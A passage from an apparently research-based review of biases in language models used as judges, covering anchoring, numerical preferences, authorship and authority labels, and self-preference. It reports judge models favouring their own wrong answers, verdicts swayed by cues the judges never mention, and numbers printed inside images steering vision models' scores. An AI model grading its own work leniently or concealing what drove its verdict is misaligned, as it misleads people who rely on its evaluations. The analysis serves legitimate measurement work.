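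The warning worked better on labels. With it, GPT-4.1 classified 74.4% of the 219 items correctly whether or not it saw a wrong label, and only 7 of 163 correct answers switched to that label. On the first model's 222 errors, though, seeing the wrong label still lowered the correction rate from 29.7% to 22.5%. Step-by-step analysis raised the rate to 36.9% without a label, but the rate was still 22.5% when the wrong label was shown.

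If the judge doesn't need the old score, leaving it out of the prompt avoids the problem.

### Scored examples and a judge's own scores

Developers sometimes put scores in the prompt to show a judge what each grade means. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judges a reference answer labelled with a score from 1 to 5. When the label was between 1 and 4, the judges tended to give scores close to it, especially DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen3 models. A reference labelled 5 did not have this effect. It still changed between 35% and 49% of scores, but agreement with human graders was among the highest of any version tested.

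The number may not have caused the pull, because the references labelled 1 to 4 were also worse answers, which GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had written to fit each score. Isolating the number's effect would require attaching different scores to the same answer.

Scored examples can also correct a judge that is too strict, by moving its scores towards those in the examples. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), they reduced a group of judges' average error on physics essays from 13.42 marks to 3.16, compared with an average difference of 6.84 marks between two human graders. The examples did not help the judges rank the essays as people did, but the human graders' own rankings had a correlation of only 0.05.

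A judge also sees its own earlier scores when it rates several qualities of a text in one reply, because each rating becomes part of the input for the next. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, had GPT-4 rate the coherence of news summaries and then their consistency with the article. GPT-4's two ratings correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. But the experts rated most summaries 4 or 5 for consistency, and such a narrow range tends to lower a correlation. Comparing the same model's scores from joint and separate calls is a cleaner test. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that scoring each dimension of an essay in its own call halved the influence of a shared overall impression.

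When a judge grades documents in a batch, the quality of the earlier ones may affect the later grades. People tend to grade a document higher after seeing poor ones, which is a contrast effect, the opposite of anchoring. *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (2024) tested language models for a similar effect by placing the same documents after either irrelevant or highly relevant ones. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, repeated the test with GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models, and tried to reduce the effect by giving the models personas. A persona with low neuroticism reduced it in six of eight set-ups for each model. However, a persona with no real influence would appear to reduce it in about four of eight by chance, and the study did not check whether the grades became more accurate. It also measured only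 the size of the shifts, so it can't show whether grades moved towards the earlier ones or away from them.

### The numbers on the scale

A judge may favour certain numbers even when the prompt contains no earlier score. When Stureborg and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate summaries from 1 to 100, the models chose 90 and 95 far more often than 92 and almost never scored below 60. In tests by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the answers the top score of 5, while GPT-4o favoured 4. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences for certain numbers were weak or absent before alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences. Changing the range of the scale reduced the bias towards certain numbers.

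Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026), in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, measured the preference by asking a judge for random numbers. They then lowered the logits of the numbers it produced too often and raised those of the others:

$$\text{corrected logit}(y)=l(y)+\lambda\left[\log U(y)-\log P_{\text{random}}(y)\right]$$

Here $l(y)$ is the original logit for score $y$, $U(y)$ is the probability of $y$ if all scores were equally likely, and $P_{\text{random}}(y)$ is the probability that the model gives $y$ as its random number. The correction strength $\lambda$ comes from a sample of human-scored texts. On a five-point scale, if the model's random number is 4 half the time instead of a fifth of the time, the correction lowers its logit for 4 by about $0.92\lambda$.

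When the request for a random number included the grading instructions, the correction raised the average correlation with human scores from 0.34 to 0.38 on summaries and from 0.62 to 0.72 on sentence similarity. Most of the gain on sentence similarity came from Llama 3.1 8B, whose correlation was only 0.07 before the correction. An older method, which estimates the preference by giving the judge an empty input such as "N/A", had a higher average correlation on two of the four tasks.

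Reversing the scale tests whether a judge follows the descriptions of the scores or the numbers. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, gave seven judges two versions of each rubric, one in which 5 meant excellent and one in which 1 did. They converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6, so a judge that followed the descriptions should give the same result both times. They also repeated the normal version to measure noise. The scale-direction bias is then the drop in agreement below that of a plain repeat:

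$$\Delta=A_{\text{repeat}}-A_{\text{reversed}}$$

For six of the judges on SummEval, the results were:

| Judge | Same score on a repeat | Same score after reversal | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% | 25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7% | 80.8% | 17 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 78.2% | 70.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79.6% | 75.5% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 80.6% | 77.9% | 3 |

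Reversing the scale accounts for much more of Gemma's disagreement than of GPT-5.4's. The two look equally robust on the reversed scale, but Gemma repeats its judgments almost perfectly when the scale stays the same. Across five benchmarks, agreement fell in 34 of 35 combinations of judge and benchmark and didn't change in the other, GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench. Model size did not protect against the effect. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had larger drops than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

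The measure counts all changes of score alike, so it doesn't reveal their cause. A judge biased towards the digit 4 might give a text 4 on both scales, even though 4 means "good" on one and "poor" on the other. A judge might also sometimes misapply the unfamiliar scale, or grade slightly more strictly. The direction of the scale can change a leaderboard whatever the cause. GPT-4o-mini's rankings of the models in BiGGen-Bench, a set of varied writing and reasoning tasks, had a correlation of only 0.29 between the two scales.

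As a remedy, Kim and colleagues averaged a score from the normal scale with one from the reversed scale. This mixed average agreed with human ratings better than a single normal score did in 13 of 14 cases. But averaging any two scores removes some noise, so the fair comparison is with the average of two scores from the same scale. In 20 such comparisons, the mixed average never clearly beat both the normal and the reversed averages. With Gemma on RewardBench, a test of helpfulness and safety, it was 2.8 points more accurate than the normal average but only 0.2 points more accurate than the reversed one. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from Gemma judging better on the reversed scale.

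### Avoiding the ends of the scale

Some judges rarely use the highest and lowest grades, a habit psychologists call central-tendency bias. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found it in models that scored a test for cognitive impairment. The patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers gave models 597 drawings, about 100 for each score.

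GPT-5 graded 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0 as a 1, and 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5 as a 4. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also moved scores towards the middle, and GPT-5 did so again on drawings from Thailand.

Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because any wrong score for a drawing that deserves a 0 must be too high. For comparison, an image model trained on clock drawings by other people made errors towards the middle on 25.6% of the drawings, against 34.0% for GPT-5.

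Reluctance to give top marks may not explain the rest. GPT-5 gave a 5 to 22 of the drawings that deserved one, but also to 26 of those that deserved a 4. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-5 can recognise an extreme case but avoids the score. However, a merely reluctant judge would still give more 5s to the better drawings. GPT-5 may not have been able to tell a 4 from a 5, or may have applied different standards from the clinicians.

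The researchers warn that errors at the extremes could affect screening. But under their rule, a score of 3 or below indicates impairment, so changing a 0 to a 1 or a 5 to a 4 doesn't change the result. These errors would matter more to a doctor tracking how severe a patient's impairment is.

Giving GPT-5 thirty scored examples raised its accuracy from 22% to 52% on drawings that deserved a 5, but only from 35% to 41% on drawings that deserved a 0. Zhang and colleagues also removed the medical terms from the prompt, in case those terms were making the model cautious. This lowered its accuracy on the best drawings to 5%.

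### Numbers written on images

An anchor can also appear inside the material that a judge is grading. In *Don't Look at the Numbers*, Shalankin (2026) had six small vision-language models, which process both images and text, rate the visual appeal of 700 street scenes from 0 to 10. He printed "Rate this image as X/10" on each picture, with X as 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10.

The printed number explained between 18% (Gemma-4-E4B) and 77% (Qwen3-VL-8B) of the variance in scores. These percentages partly reflect the design, since the numbers covered the whole scale and the pictures were all street scenes. When the number was 2, 4, 6 or 8, Qwen3-VL-8B returned it whatever the picture showed. Asking the models to analyse the image step by step did not remove the effect.

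Shalankin reports that the printed numbers changed scores 2.5 times as much as damage to the image did, averaged over heavy and mild damage. But blurring the images until they were almost unrecognisable lowered scores by 2.15 points, about as much as the printed numbers shifted them on average (2.09 points).

The printed text was also an instruction, so the models may have been following it rather than anchoring. On three of the models, Shalankin tried other wordings, including "Score: X/10", "Another person rated this X/10" and the number alone. All had some effect, although the number alone had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B. "Score: X/10" had the strongest effect, so the effect did not require an explicit instruction. Attributing the number to another person generally had the weakest effect, even though another person's rating is the best reason of the four to adjust a score.

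## Do models trust a judgement more because of who made it?

People often distrust a computer's predictions even when they are better than a human expert's, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. Language models may have picked up this tendency from the human-written text they learn from. To test this, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked models to rate their trust in human experts and algorithms, and also had models bet on one or the other after seeing how well each had predicted. The models favoured one in their ratings and the other in their bets.

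### Ratings of trust

In mid-2024, Bo and colleagues gave eight models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic a list of 27 tasks, from piloting a plane to recommending music. For each task, the models rated from 1 to 100 how much they trusted an algorithm and a suitable human, such as a pilot or a radio DJ. Each model went through the list 100 times, with the tasks and the two sources in random order.

All eight models gave the humans higher ratings on average. The gap ranged from 5 points for Claude 3 Sonnet to 31 for Llama 3 70B, and averaged 21 points in the smaller models and 16 in the larger ones. Five of the models significantly favoured the human on every task. Most of the tasks came from a survey by Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in which people favoured the human on 77% of them.

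The wording disadvantaged the algorithm by comparing a human expert with an algorithm of unknown quality. When Bo and colleagues described the algorithm as an expert too, for example as an "autonomous driving algorithm", the gap narrowed, but every model still favoured the human. Calling it an "LLM agent" widened the gap.

### Bets on a track record

The betting experiment used six tasks, including diagnosing heart disease, predicting students' performance and predicting whether offenders would reoffend. Each prompt listed ten past cases with the human's prediction, the algorithm's prediction and the actual outcome. One source was 90% accurate and the other 50%, with the human more accurate in half of the prompts and the algorithm in the other half. The model then had to bet an imaginary $100 on which of them would get the next case right.

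A model that always chose the better source would choose the algorithm half the time. On average, the models chose it about 70% of the time for students' performance and for reoffending. The preference for the algorithm was weakest for heart disease, where they chose the algorithm 53% of the time and the cardiologist 35%, and made no clear choice in the rest.

To measure how much the label mattered, Bo and colleagues used a relative risk:

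$$RR=\frac{P(\text{backs the better source}\mid\text{it is the algorithm})}{P(\text{backs the better source}\mid\text{it is the human})}$$

Suppose a model bets on the better source in 90 of 100 prompts where the algorithm is better, but in only 50 of 100 where the human is better. The relative risk is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the model is 80% more likely to bet correctly when the algorithm is better. Over all 200 prompts, it bets on the algorithm 90 times correctly and 50 times incorrectly, for a total of 140 times, or 70%.

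In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the relative risk was significantly above 1, and in three it was significantly below 1. The median for the two Claude 3 models was 1.74. The highest value, 66, was for Claude 3 Haiku on the reoffending task. Since the numerator can't exceed 1, Haiku must have backed the better human in less than 2% of prompts.

A value near 1 shows only that the label made little difference. GPT-4 Turbo had no consistent preference because it usually chose the better source, while Llama 3.1 8B had none because it chose roughly at random.

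### The 2026 rerun

In January 2026, Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments with six newer models: GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Llama 4 models. The average gap in trust was now close to zero. Only GPT-5 had a significant gap, which favoured algorithms. Yet all six models gave the algorithm the higher rating significantly more often than chance. Both results can hold if the algorithm's rating was often slightly higher and the human's was sometimes much higher.

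The bets improved too. The researchers' regressions imply roughly these chances of backing the better source on a typical task:

| Models | Better source is the human | Better source is the algorithm | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller, 2024 | 31% | 78% | 2.5 |
| Larger, 2024 | 68% | 97% | 1.4 |
| Smaller, 2026 | 93% | 98% | 1.05 |
| Larger, 2026 | 96% | over 99% | 1.03 |

The remaining bias towards algorithms in 2026 was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06), but this may be a ceiling effect, since the newer models got nearly every bet right. Measured in odds, the bias shrank much less. For the smaller models, the odds of a correct bet were higher when the algorithm was the better source, by a factor of 7.7 in 2024 and 4.3 in 2026. Closer track records, such as 70% against 60%, would make the test harder.

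Bo and colleagues suggest that the ratings may have changed because newer models reason better and because their training text reflects warmer public attitudes to AI. They did not test either explanation.

### What ratings and bets can show

Bo and colleagues borrow two terms from economics, treating the ratings as stated preferences, which people report, and the bets as revealed preferences, which researchers infer from people's choices. On the six tasks that both experiments used, the typical 2024 model favoured the human 2.6 times as often in its ratings as in its bets. In 2026, all six models instead favoured the human less often in their ratings than in their bets.

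This difference is not necessarily an inconsistency, because the two prompts contain different questions. The rating prompt gives no performance data, so the answer depends on what the model has learned about pilots and algorithms in general. Someone can reasonably expect experts to outperform algorithms in general and still back a particular algorithm with a better record.

Backing the algorithm with the worse record is harder to defend. Suppose a model expects algorithms to be right 80% of the time and humans 70%, and gives each expectation as much weight as $n$ past predictions. It then sees the algorithm get five out of ten right and the human nine. Its new estimates are

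$$\text{algorithm: }\frac{0.8n+5}{n+10},\qquad \text{human: }\frac{0.7n+9}{n+10}$$

The algorithm stays ahead only if $0.1n$ is greater than 4, so $n$ must be above 40. The model's expectations would then have to count for more than four times as much as the record in the prompt. This could not justify most of the 2024 models' bets, because those models' ratings favoured the human.

Something other than an attitude to algorithms could explain the bets. The heart disease prompt begins "We've built an algorithm", which may suggest that the user wants the algorithm to win. The model may also just favour the word "Algorithm" over "Cardiologist", as with the colour names in Yin and colleagues' experiment. As a check, Bo and colleagues had models choose between two algorithms with arbitrary names and found no consistent preference. This suggests that the preference in the bets came from describing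 one source as human and the other as an algorithm, but it doesn't show which part of the description caused it.

### The same text under different names

A researcher can also keep a text the same and change only its supposed author. Germani and Spitale (2025) did this in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, a preprint later published in *Science Advances*. They had four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral Large) each write 50 statements on each of 24 topics, such as vaccine mandates and Taiwan's sovereignty. Each model then rated its agreement with all 4,800 statements from 0 to 1. It rated each statement once with no author given and nine times with different authors, such as "a person", "a person from China" or a named model, for a total of 192,000 ratings across the four models.

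When no author was named, average agreement with the statements was generally above 90%, whichever model had written them. Attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement. The largest average drop was 6.2 points, for DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. On politics and international relations, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 5 points was not statistically significant. The attribution had no visible effect on environmental topics, and DeepSeek's agreement with statements about the war in Gaza rose by about a point.

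DeepSeek rated one statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 0.85 when the author was "a person" and at 0 when the author was "a person from China". Its explanation was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 0.95 to 0 when the author became "a person from the USA", because the statement did not match the American system.

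These examples look more like a different reading of the task than distrust of a nationality. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models judge a statement from the viewpoint they expect its author to hold. That is still an error, because the models were asked how far they themselves agreed with the text.

The preprint provides only slight evidence for another claim in the University of Zurich's press release, *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, that the models trusted humans more than other AIs. Attributing a statement to an LLM lowered agreement by 0.3 to 0.9 points in three of the models, but attributing it to "a person" also lowered it a little. In o3-mini, both labels raised agreement by about 0.6 points.

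Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, found a much larger preference for human authors. They used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in many styles, and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. People and models then chose which of the two versions better matched the style. The percentages choosing GPT-4's version were:

| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
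|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
| 13 models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 |

Swapping the labels moved the models' choices by 34 points and people's by 14. Queneau's name was slightly relevant, since he invented the styles and a version by him should match them well. But the effect was about as large when Haverals and Martin told the models only that one version was "AI-authored" and the other "Human-authored".

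The difference in method may explain why this effect is so much larger than the one Germani and Spitale found. Here, the models had to choose between two versions of roughly equal quality with opposite labels, so even a weak preference could decide the result. In Germani and Spitale's study, the models rated one statement at a time and agreed with nearly all of them.

In a more recent test on logic, labels influenced people but made little difference to the models. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) had 505 people and three models rate the logic of news comments, some of which contained fallacies, from 1 to 5. People gave the fallacious comments an average of 3.35 when they were labelled as written by a human, 2.53 when labelled as written by an AI, and 2.40 when unlabelled. For GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, no two labels produced significantly different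 ratings. This could be because the models are newer or because a fallacy is easier to identify than a good style.

The University of Zurich recommends running an evaluation twice, with and without the source. A change in the verdict shows that the source influenced it, but not whether that influence was justified.

### When an expert's opinion is evidence

Unlike an author's nationality, which doesn't make an argument better or worse, an expert's opinion is evidence about the answer to a question. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested how 11 open-weight models use such evidence. They added a line to multiple-choice questions saying that someone, such as a professor or a high-school student, thought the answer was B. The endorsed answer was sometimes wrong.

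An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of medical exam questions correctly without an endorsement. With one, its accuracy changed by the following number of points:

| Endorser | Right answer endorsed | Wrong answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

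Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias. But giving a physician more weight than a student is sensible, and whether this model gave the physician too much depends on how often physicians are right. With a physician's endorsement, it scored 92.4% when the endorsement was right and 18.7% when it was wrong. If physicians are right with probability $q$, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the questions, its expected accuracy is

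$$0.924q+0.187(1-q)$$

This is higher than 54.3% whenever $q$ is above about 0.48. A physician who was right 90% of the time would raise the model's accuracy to 85%. The model's reaction to students is harder to justify, because even their correct endorsements lowered its accuracy.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) told four models that up to nine experts, friends or other LLMs had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. That answer was wrong half the time. On reading-comprehension questions, the models repeated the wrong answer 37% of the time when it was attributed to nine experts and 16% of the time when it was attributed to nine LLMs. When they weren't told anyone else's answer, they were wrong on 10% to 12% of these questions.

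Bajaj and Tiganj conclude that the models are biased towards experts, since the answers carried no information on average. However, the models saw each question separately and had no way of finding this out. A fairer test is whether they gave nine experts more weight than nine real experts would deserve. If each is right with probability $q$ and they make their mistakes independently, their agreement should shift the log-odds of the answer by

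$$9\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Bajaj and Tiganj measured this shift for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, on the reading questions where the group was wrong. It was 7.97 for experts, 3.70 for LLMs and 2.31 for friends, which gives $q$ values of 71%, 60% and 56%. Llama therefore moved about as far as it should have if each expert was right 71% of the time, which is not obviously too much. The 60% for LLMs looks low, since the four models were right on nearly 90% of these questions without help. But LLMs may make the same mistakes, in which case nine that agree are little more evidence than one.

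When an expert and an LLM disagreed, the models seldom changed their original answer. When they did change it on the reading questions, they sided with the expert 91% of the time. When the human was a friend instead, they sided with the LLM 60% of the time, so expertise mattered more than being human. In Bo and colleagues' betting task, models favoured algorithms over experts, but the prompts showed a track record and described the other source as an algorithm rather than an LLM.

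### Citations

A citation can make a claim look more authoritative without adding evidence. In *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) attached real and invented citations to true and false claims about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They measured how often seven models gave factually wrong answers.

Invented citations raised error rates most when the claim was true, by 22 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 20 for GPT-5.4 mini, 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3 for DeepSeek V3.2. When the claim was false, they lowered the error rates of Llama, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude by between 7 and 14 points. The pattern in these three models fits a general increase in doubt about claims, whether true or false, and the models don't seem to have deferred to the citations.

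Some of that doubt may have been reasonable, because half of the citations came from a different field from the claim, and a medical claim that cites a law journal should be checked. The journal's prestige and the region suggested by the author's surname made almost no difference. If a model deferred to authority, we would expect it to give a leading journal more weight than an obscure one.

Tests of how citations affect LLM judges often change other features of the answers too. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), for example, a language model adds invented studies and academic jargon to the wrong answer and rewrites the right answer in a casual, hesitant or unformatted style. A judge that then picks the wrong answer may be responding to the citations, the confident tone or the other answer's poor presentation.

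A judge's explanation may not reveal a source's influence either. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that swapping cues about the answers changed judges' verdicts, especially when the cues concerned time or education. The judges rarely mentioned the cue, even when their verdicts changed sharply. DeepSeek's remarks about Chinese authors were unusually explicit by comparison.

### Measuring how much trust is warranted

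The estimates for physicians and groups of experts depend on how reliable those people are, which the experiments did not establish. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) avoids this problem by specifying the reliability of each source. In each of its 324 scenarios, a model works with an imperfect partner and decides three times whether to rely on the partner, check its work or help it. The prompt gives the rules and costs, so the researchers could calculate the best decision at each step.

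GPT-5.6 Sol made the best decision 99% of the time, compared with 81% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.8 27B. The mistakes often came from too little trust. In 32 scenarios, checking a partner's work cost more than it was worth, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that reduced the expected loss by only 0.046.

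Chu and Huang also compared pairs of decisions made after different histories with the same partner. Sonnet 5 changed its decision whenever the evidence called for a change, and never otherwise. But both decisions were the best available in only 86% of the pairs. In one pair, the cheapest course was to keep a basic contract after the partner succeeded and switch to a performance contract after it failed. Sonnet 5 chose the performance contract after the success and a more protective guaranteed contract after the failure. It adjusted in the right direction but started from too little trust.

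## Do model judges favour their own writing?

When a judge picks its own answer over another model's, it may be biased, or its answer may be better. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared judges' verdicts on MT-Bench with human votes and could not tell which explanation was right. Later studies added independent measures of quality, then controls for mistakes a judge would make regardless of who wrote the answers. Most estimates of self-preference have shrunk as the controls improved, but some models still show it.

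### Why a win rate is not enough

Suppose a judge compares its own answers to 100 questions with another model's. According to independent labels, its answer is better on 60 questions, but it picks its own on 70. A perfect judge would pick its own answer 60% of the time, so the 10-point gap is a better measure of self-preference than the 70% alone.

That gap is the difference between two kinds of error. For example, a judge might pick its own answer in 54 of the 60 cases where that answer is better and in 16 of the 40 where it is worse. Its answers then get 16 wins they don't deserve and lose 6 they do, a net gain of 10.

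Even the 16 undeserved wins may not be favouritism. The judge probably found those 40 questions difficult, so it may also struggle to tell good answers to them from bad ones. To check, we can replace its 40 losing answers with equally poor answers from a third model and run the comparisons again. If the judge picks 14 of those, most of the undeserved wins come from poor judgement on hard questions, and only two come from something specific to its own answers. Without this noise baseline, we can't tell whether favouritism or poor judgement produced the 10-point gap. Some of the gap could also be chance, since its standard error is about 4.6 points with only 100 questions.

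### Recognising its own text

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tests whether judges favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised news articles. Each model was then given its own summary and one by another model or a person, both unlabelled. It chose the better summary in one prompt and the one it had written in another. The researchers averaged each model's answer probabilities over both orders, because swapping the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of pairs, GPT-3.5's in 58% and Llama 2's in 89%.

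GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The study had no independent measure of quality, but it found an indirect sign of bias. If GPT-4 gives its own summary a 0.7 probability of being better than Llama 2's, and Llama 2 agrees, Llama 2 should give its own summary a probability of 0.3. For every pair of models, the two probabilities added up to more than 1, so at least one model was overrating its own work. This doesn't show that models favour their summaries because they recognise them. Two people with different tastes would each write in the style they like and prefer the result, even if they forgot who wrote what.

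Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. With 500 training examples, both passed 90% accuracy, and self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. However, models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary, showed the same relationship between the two. The researchers took this as evidence against a confounding effect of fine-tuning, but a general change in how the models compare texts could also have changed both scores. Fine-tuning for recognition also made the models more confident in their choices.

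Adding labels to show who wrote each summary gave mixed results. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed their preferences when the labels were swapped. The labels had no clear effect on the other set or for Llama 2.

### Tasks with checkable answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems (MATH500), MMLU questions and short programs (MBPP+), all of which have checkable answers. Each of eleven open-weight judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, with each pair shown in both orders. Judges that solved more problems picked their own answers more often (correlations between 0.77 and 0.82) and also judged more accurately.

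To separate merit from bias, Chen and colleagues looked at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct. Some of the results on MATH500, in percent, were:

| Judge | Picks its own answer, all questions | Share of those picks that are correct, where one answer is right | Picks its own answer when only the other is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 76 | 30 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 | 81 | 64 |
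| Qwen2.5 7B | 36 | 94 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 | 97 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55 | 97 | 86 |

When Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answer, that answer was nearly always right. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Chen and colleagues concluded that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are more likely to favour their own answers when those answers are wrong. Llama 3.3 70B is an exception on this test, so strength alone doesn't explain the pattern.

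The 86% is also an unweighted average across the seven opponents. The rate was 53% against GPT-4o and 100% against five weaker models. Those models rarely solve a problem that Qwen2.5 72B gets wrong, so the 100% figures probably come from only a few problems.

A judge may pick its own wrong answer simply because it repeats the mistake that led to it. For example, it may mishandle a fraction when solving a problem and again when checking the answer. Reasoning before the verdict gives it another chance to find the error. With step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5 14B's rate of picking its own wrong answers on MATH500 fell from 60% to 27%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 34% to 21%. Models trained to reason at length mostly had even lower rates, but each model judged its own answers, so the rates are based on different sets of mistakes.

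### Another model's mistakes as a baseline

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the noise baseline. They took questions where the judge's own answer had lost to a reference answer, replaced the judge's answer with another model's losing answer, and compared how likely the judge was to pick each losing answer. They tested 16 models, repeating the set-ups of four earlier studies, including those of Panickssery and Chen.

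Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The average hides large differences, as these results show:

| Judge and task | Picks own losing answer (%) | Picks another model's losing answer (%) | Excess (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5 | 20.6 | 22.9 | 324 |
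| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH500 | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1 | 32.3 | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4 | 25.2 | −3.8 | 50 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2 | 70.0 | −22.8 | 104 |

On the news summaries from the 2024 study, GPT-4 picked its own losing summary less often than another model's, which is the opposite of self-preference. GPT-5 decided which summaries lost, so this result depends on GPT-5's judgements.

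The 10.4% average understates self-preference in some judges because it includes negative results such as GPT-4's. More than a third of the measured self-preference remained for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU and for Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500. Attempts to remove the bias, such as steering a model's internal activations, should therefore start with the cases that exceed the baseline.

The baseline is imperfect because a judge's own wrong answer matches its mistaken reasoning, while another model's wrong answer may contain an error the judge can see. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by using only replacement answers with the same mistake, and got consistent but less precise results. They also retested step-by-step reasoning, which sometimes reduced the excess but often increased it in Qwen models and on MMLU. Part of the improvement that Chen and colleagues reported may therefore have come from better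 judgement in general rather than less favouritism.

The baseline matters for newer models too. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs would pass individual tests, which a computer could check. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failures by the rate at which it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. This ratio, which corrects for judges that are lenient to everyone, was 20 for GPT-5, 6 for gpt-oss-120B and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

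GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so it rarely missed other models' errors. Its own programs probably failed in subtler ways, and errors that it missed when writing a program would be hard for it to spot afterwards. Its ratio therefore does not mean that it was 20 times as lenient towards the same mistake. On a test of simple instructions, such as avoiding commas, its ratio was 1.5 (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.5), so it showed no clear bias. More reasoning did not reduce self-preference on that test.

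Self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two answers than when they scored one answer at a time. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points too high.

### Pairs of equal quality

Many tasks have no answer key, so *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looked for pairs of equally good answers instead. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Scoring cost $78, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human graders.

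Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The researchers counted how often it picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, they took pairs of equally good answers by other models, designated one as the target, and counted how often the judge picked the target both times. The bias is the difference:

$$\beta=P(\text{picks own answer in both orders})-P(\text{picks target in both orders})$$

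Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. For example:

| Judge | Own answer (%) | Baseline (%) | Bias (points) | Accuracy on clear-cut pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1 | 43.4 | 30.7 | 87 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8 | 41.6 | 15.2 | 81 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 49.9 | 39.9 | 10.0 | 85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (0324) | 39.5 | 37.1 | 2.4 | 82 |
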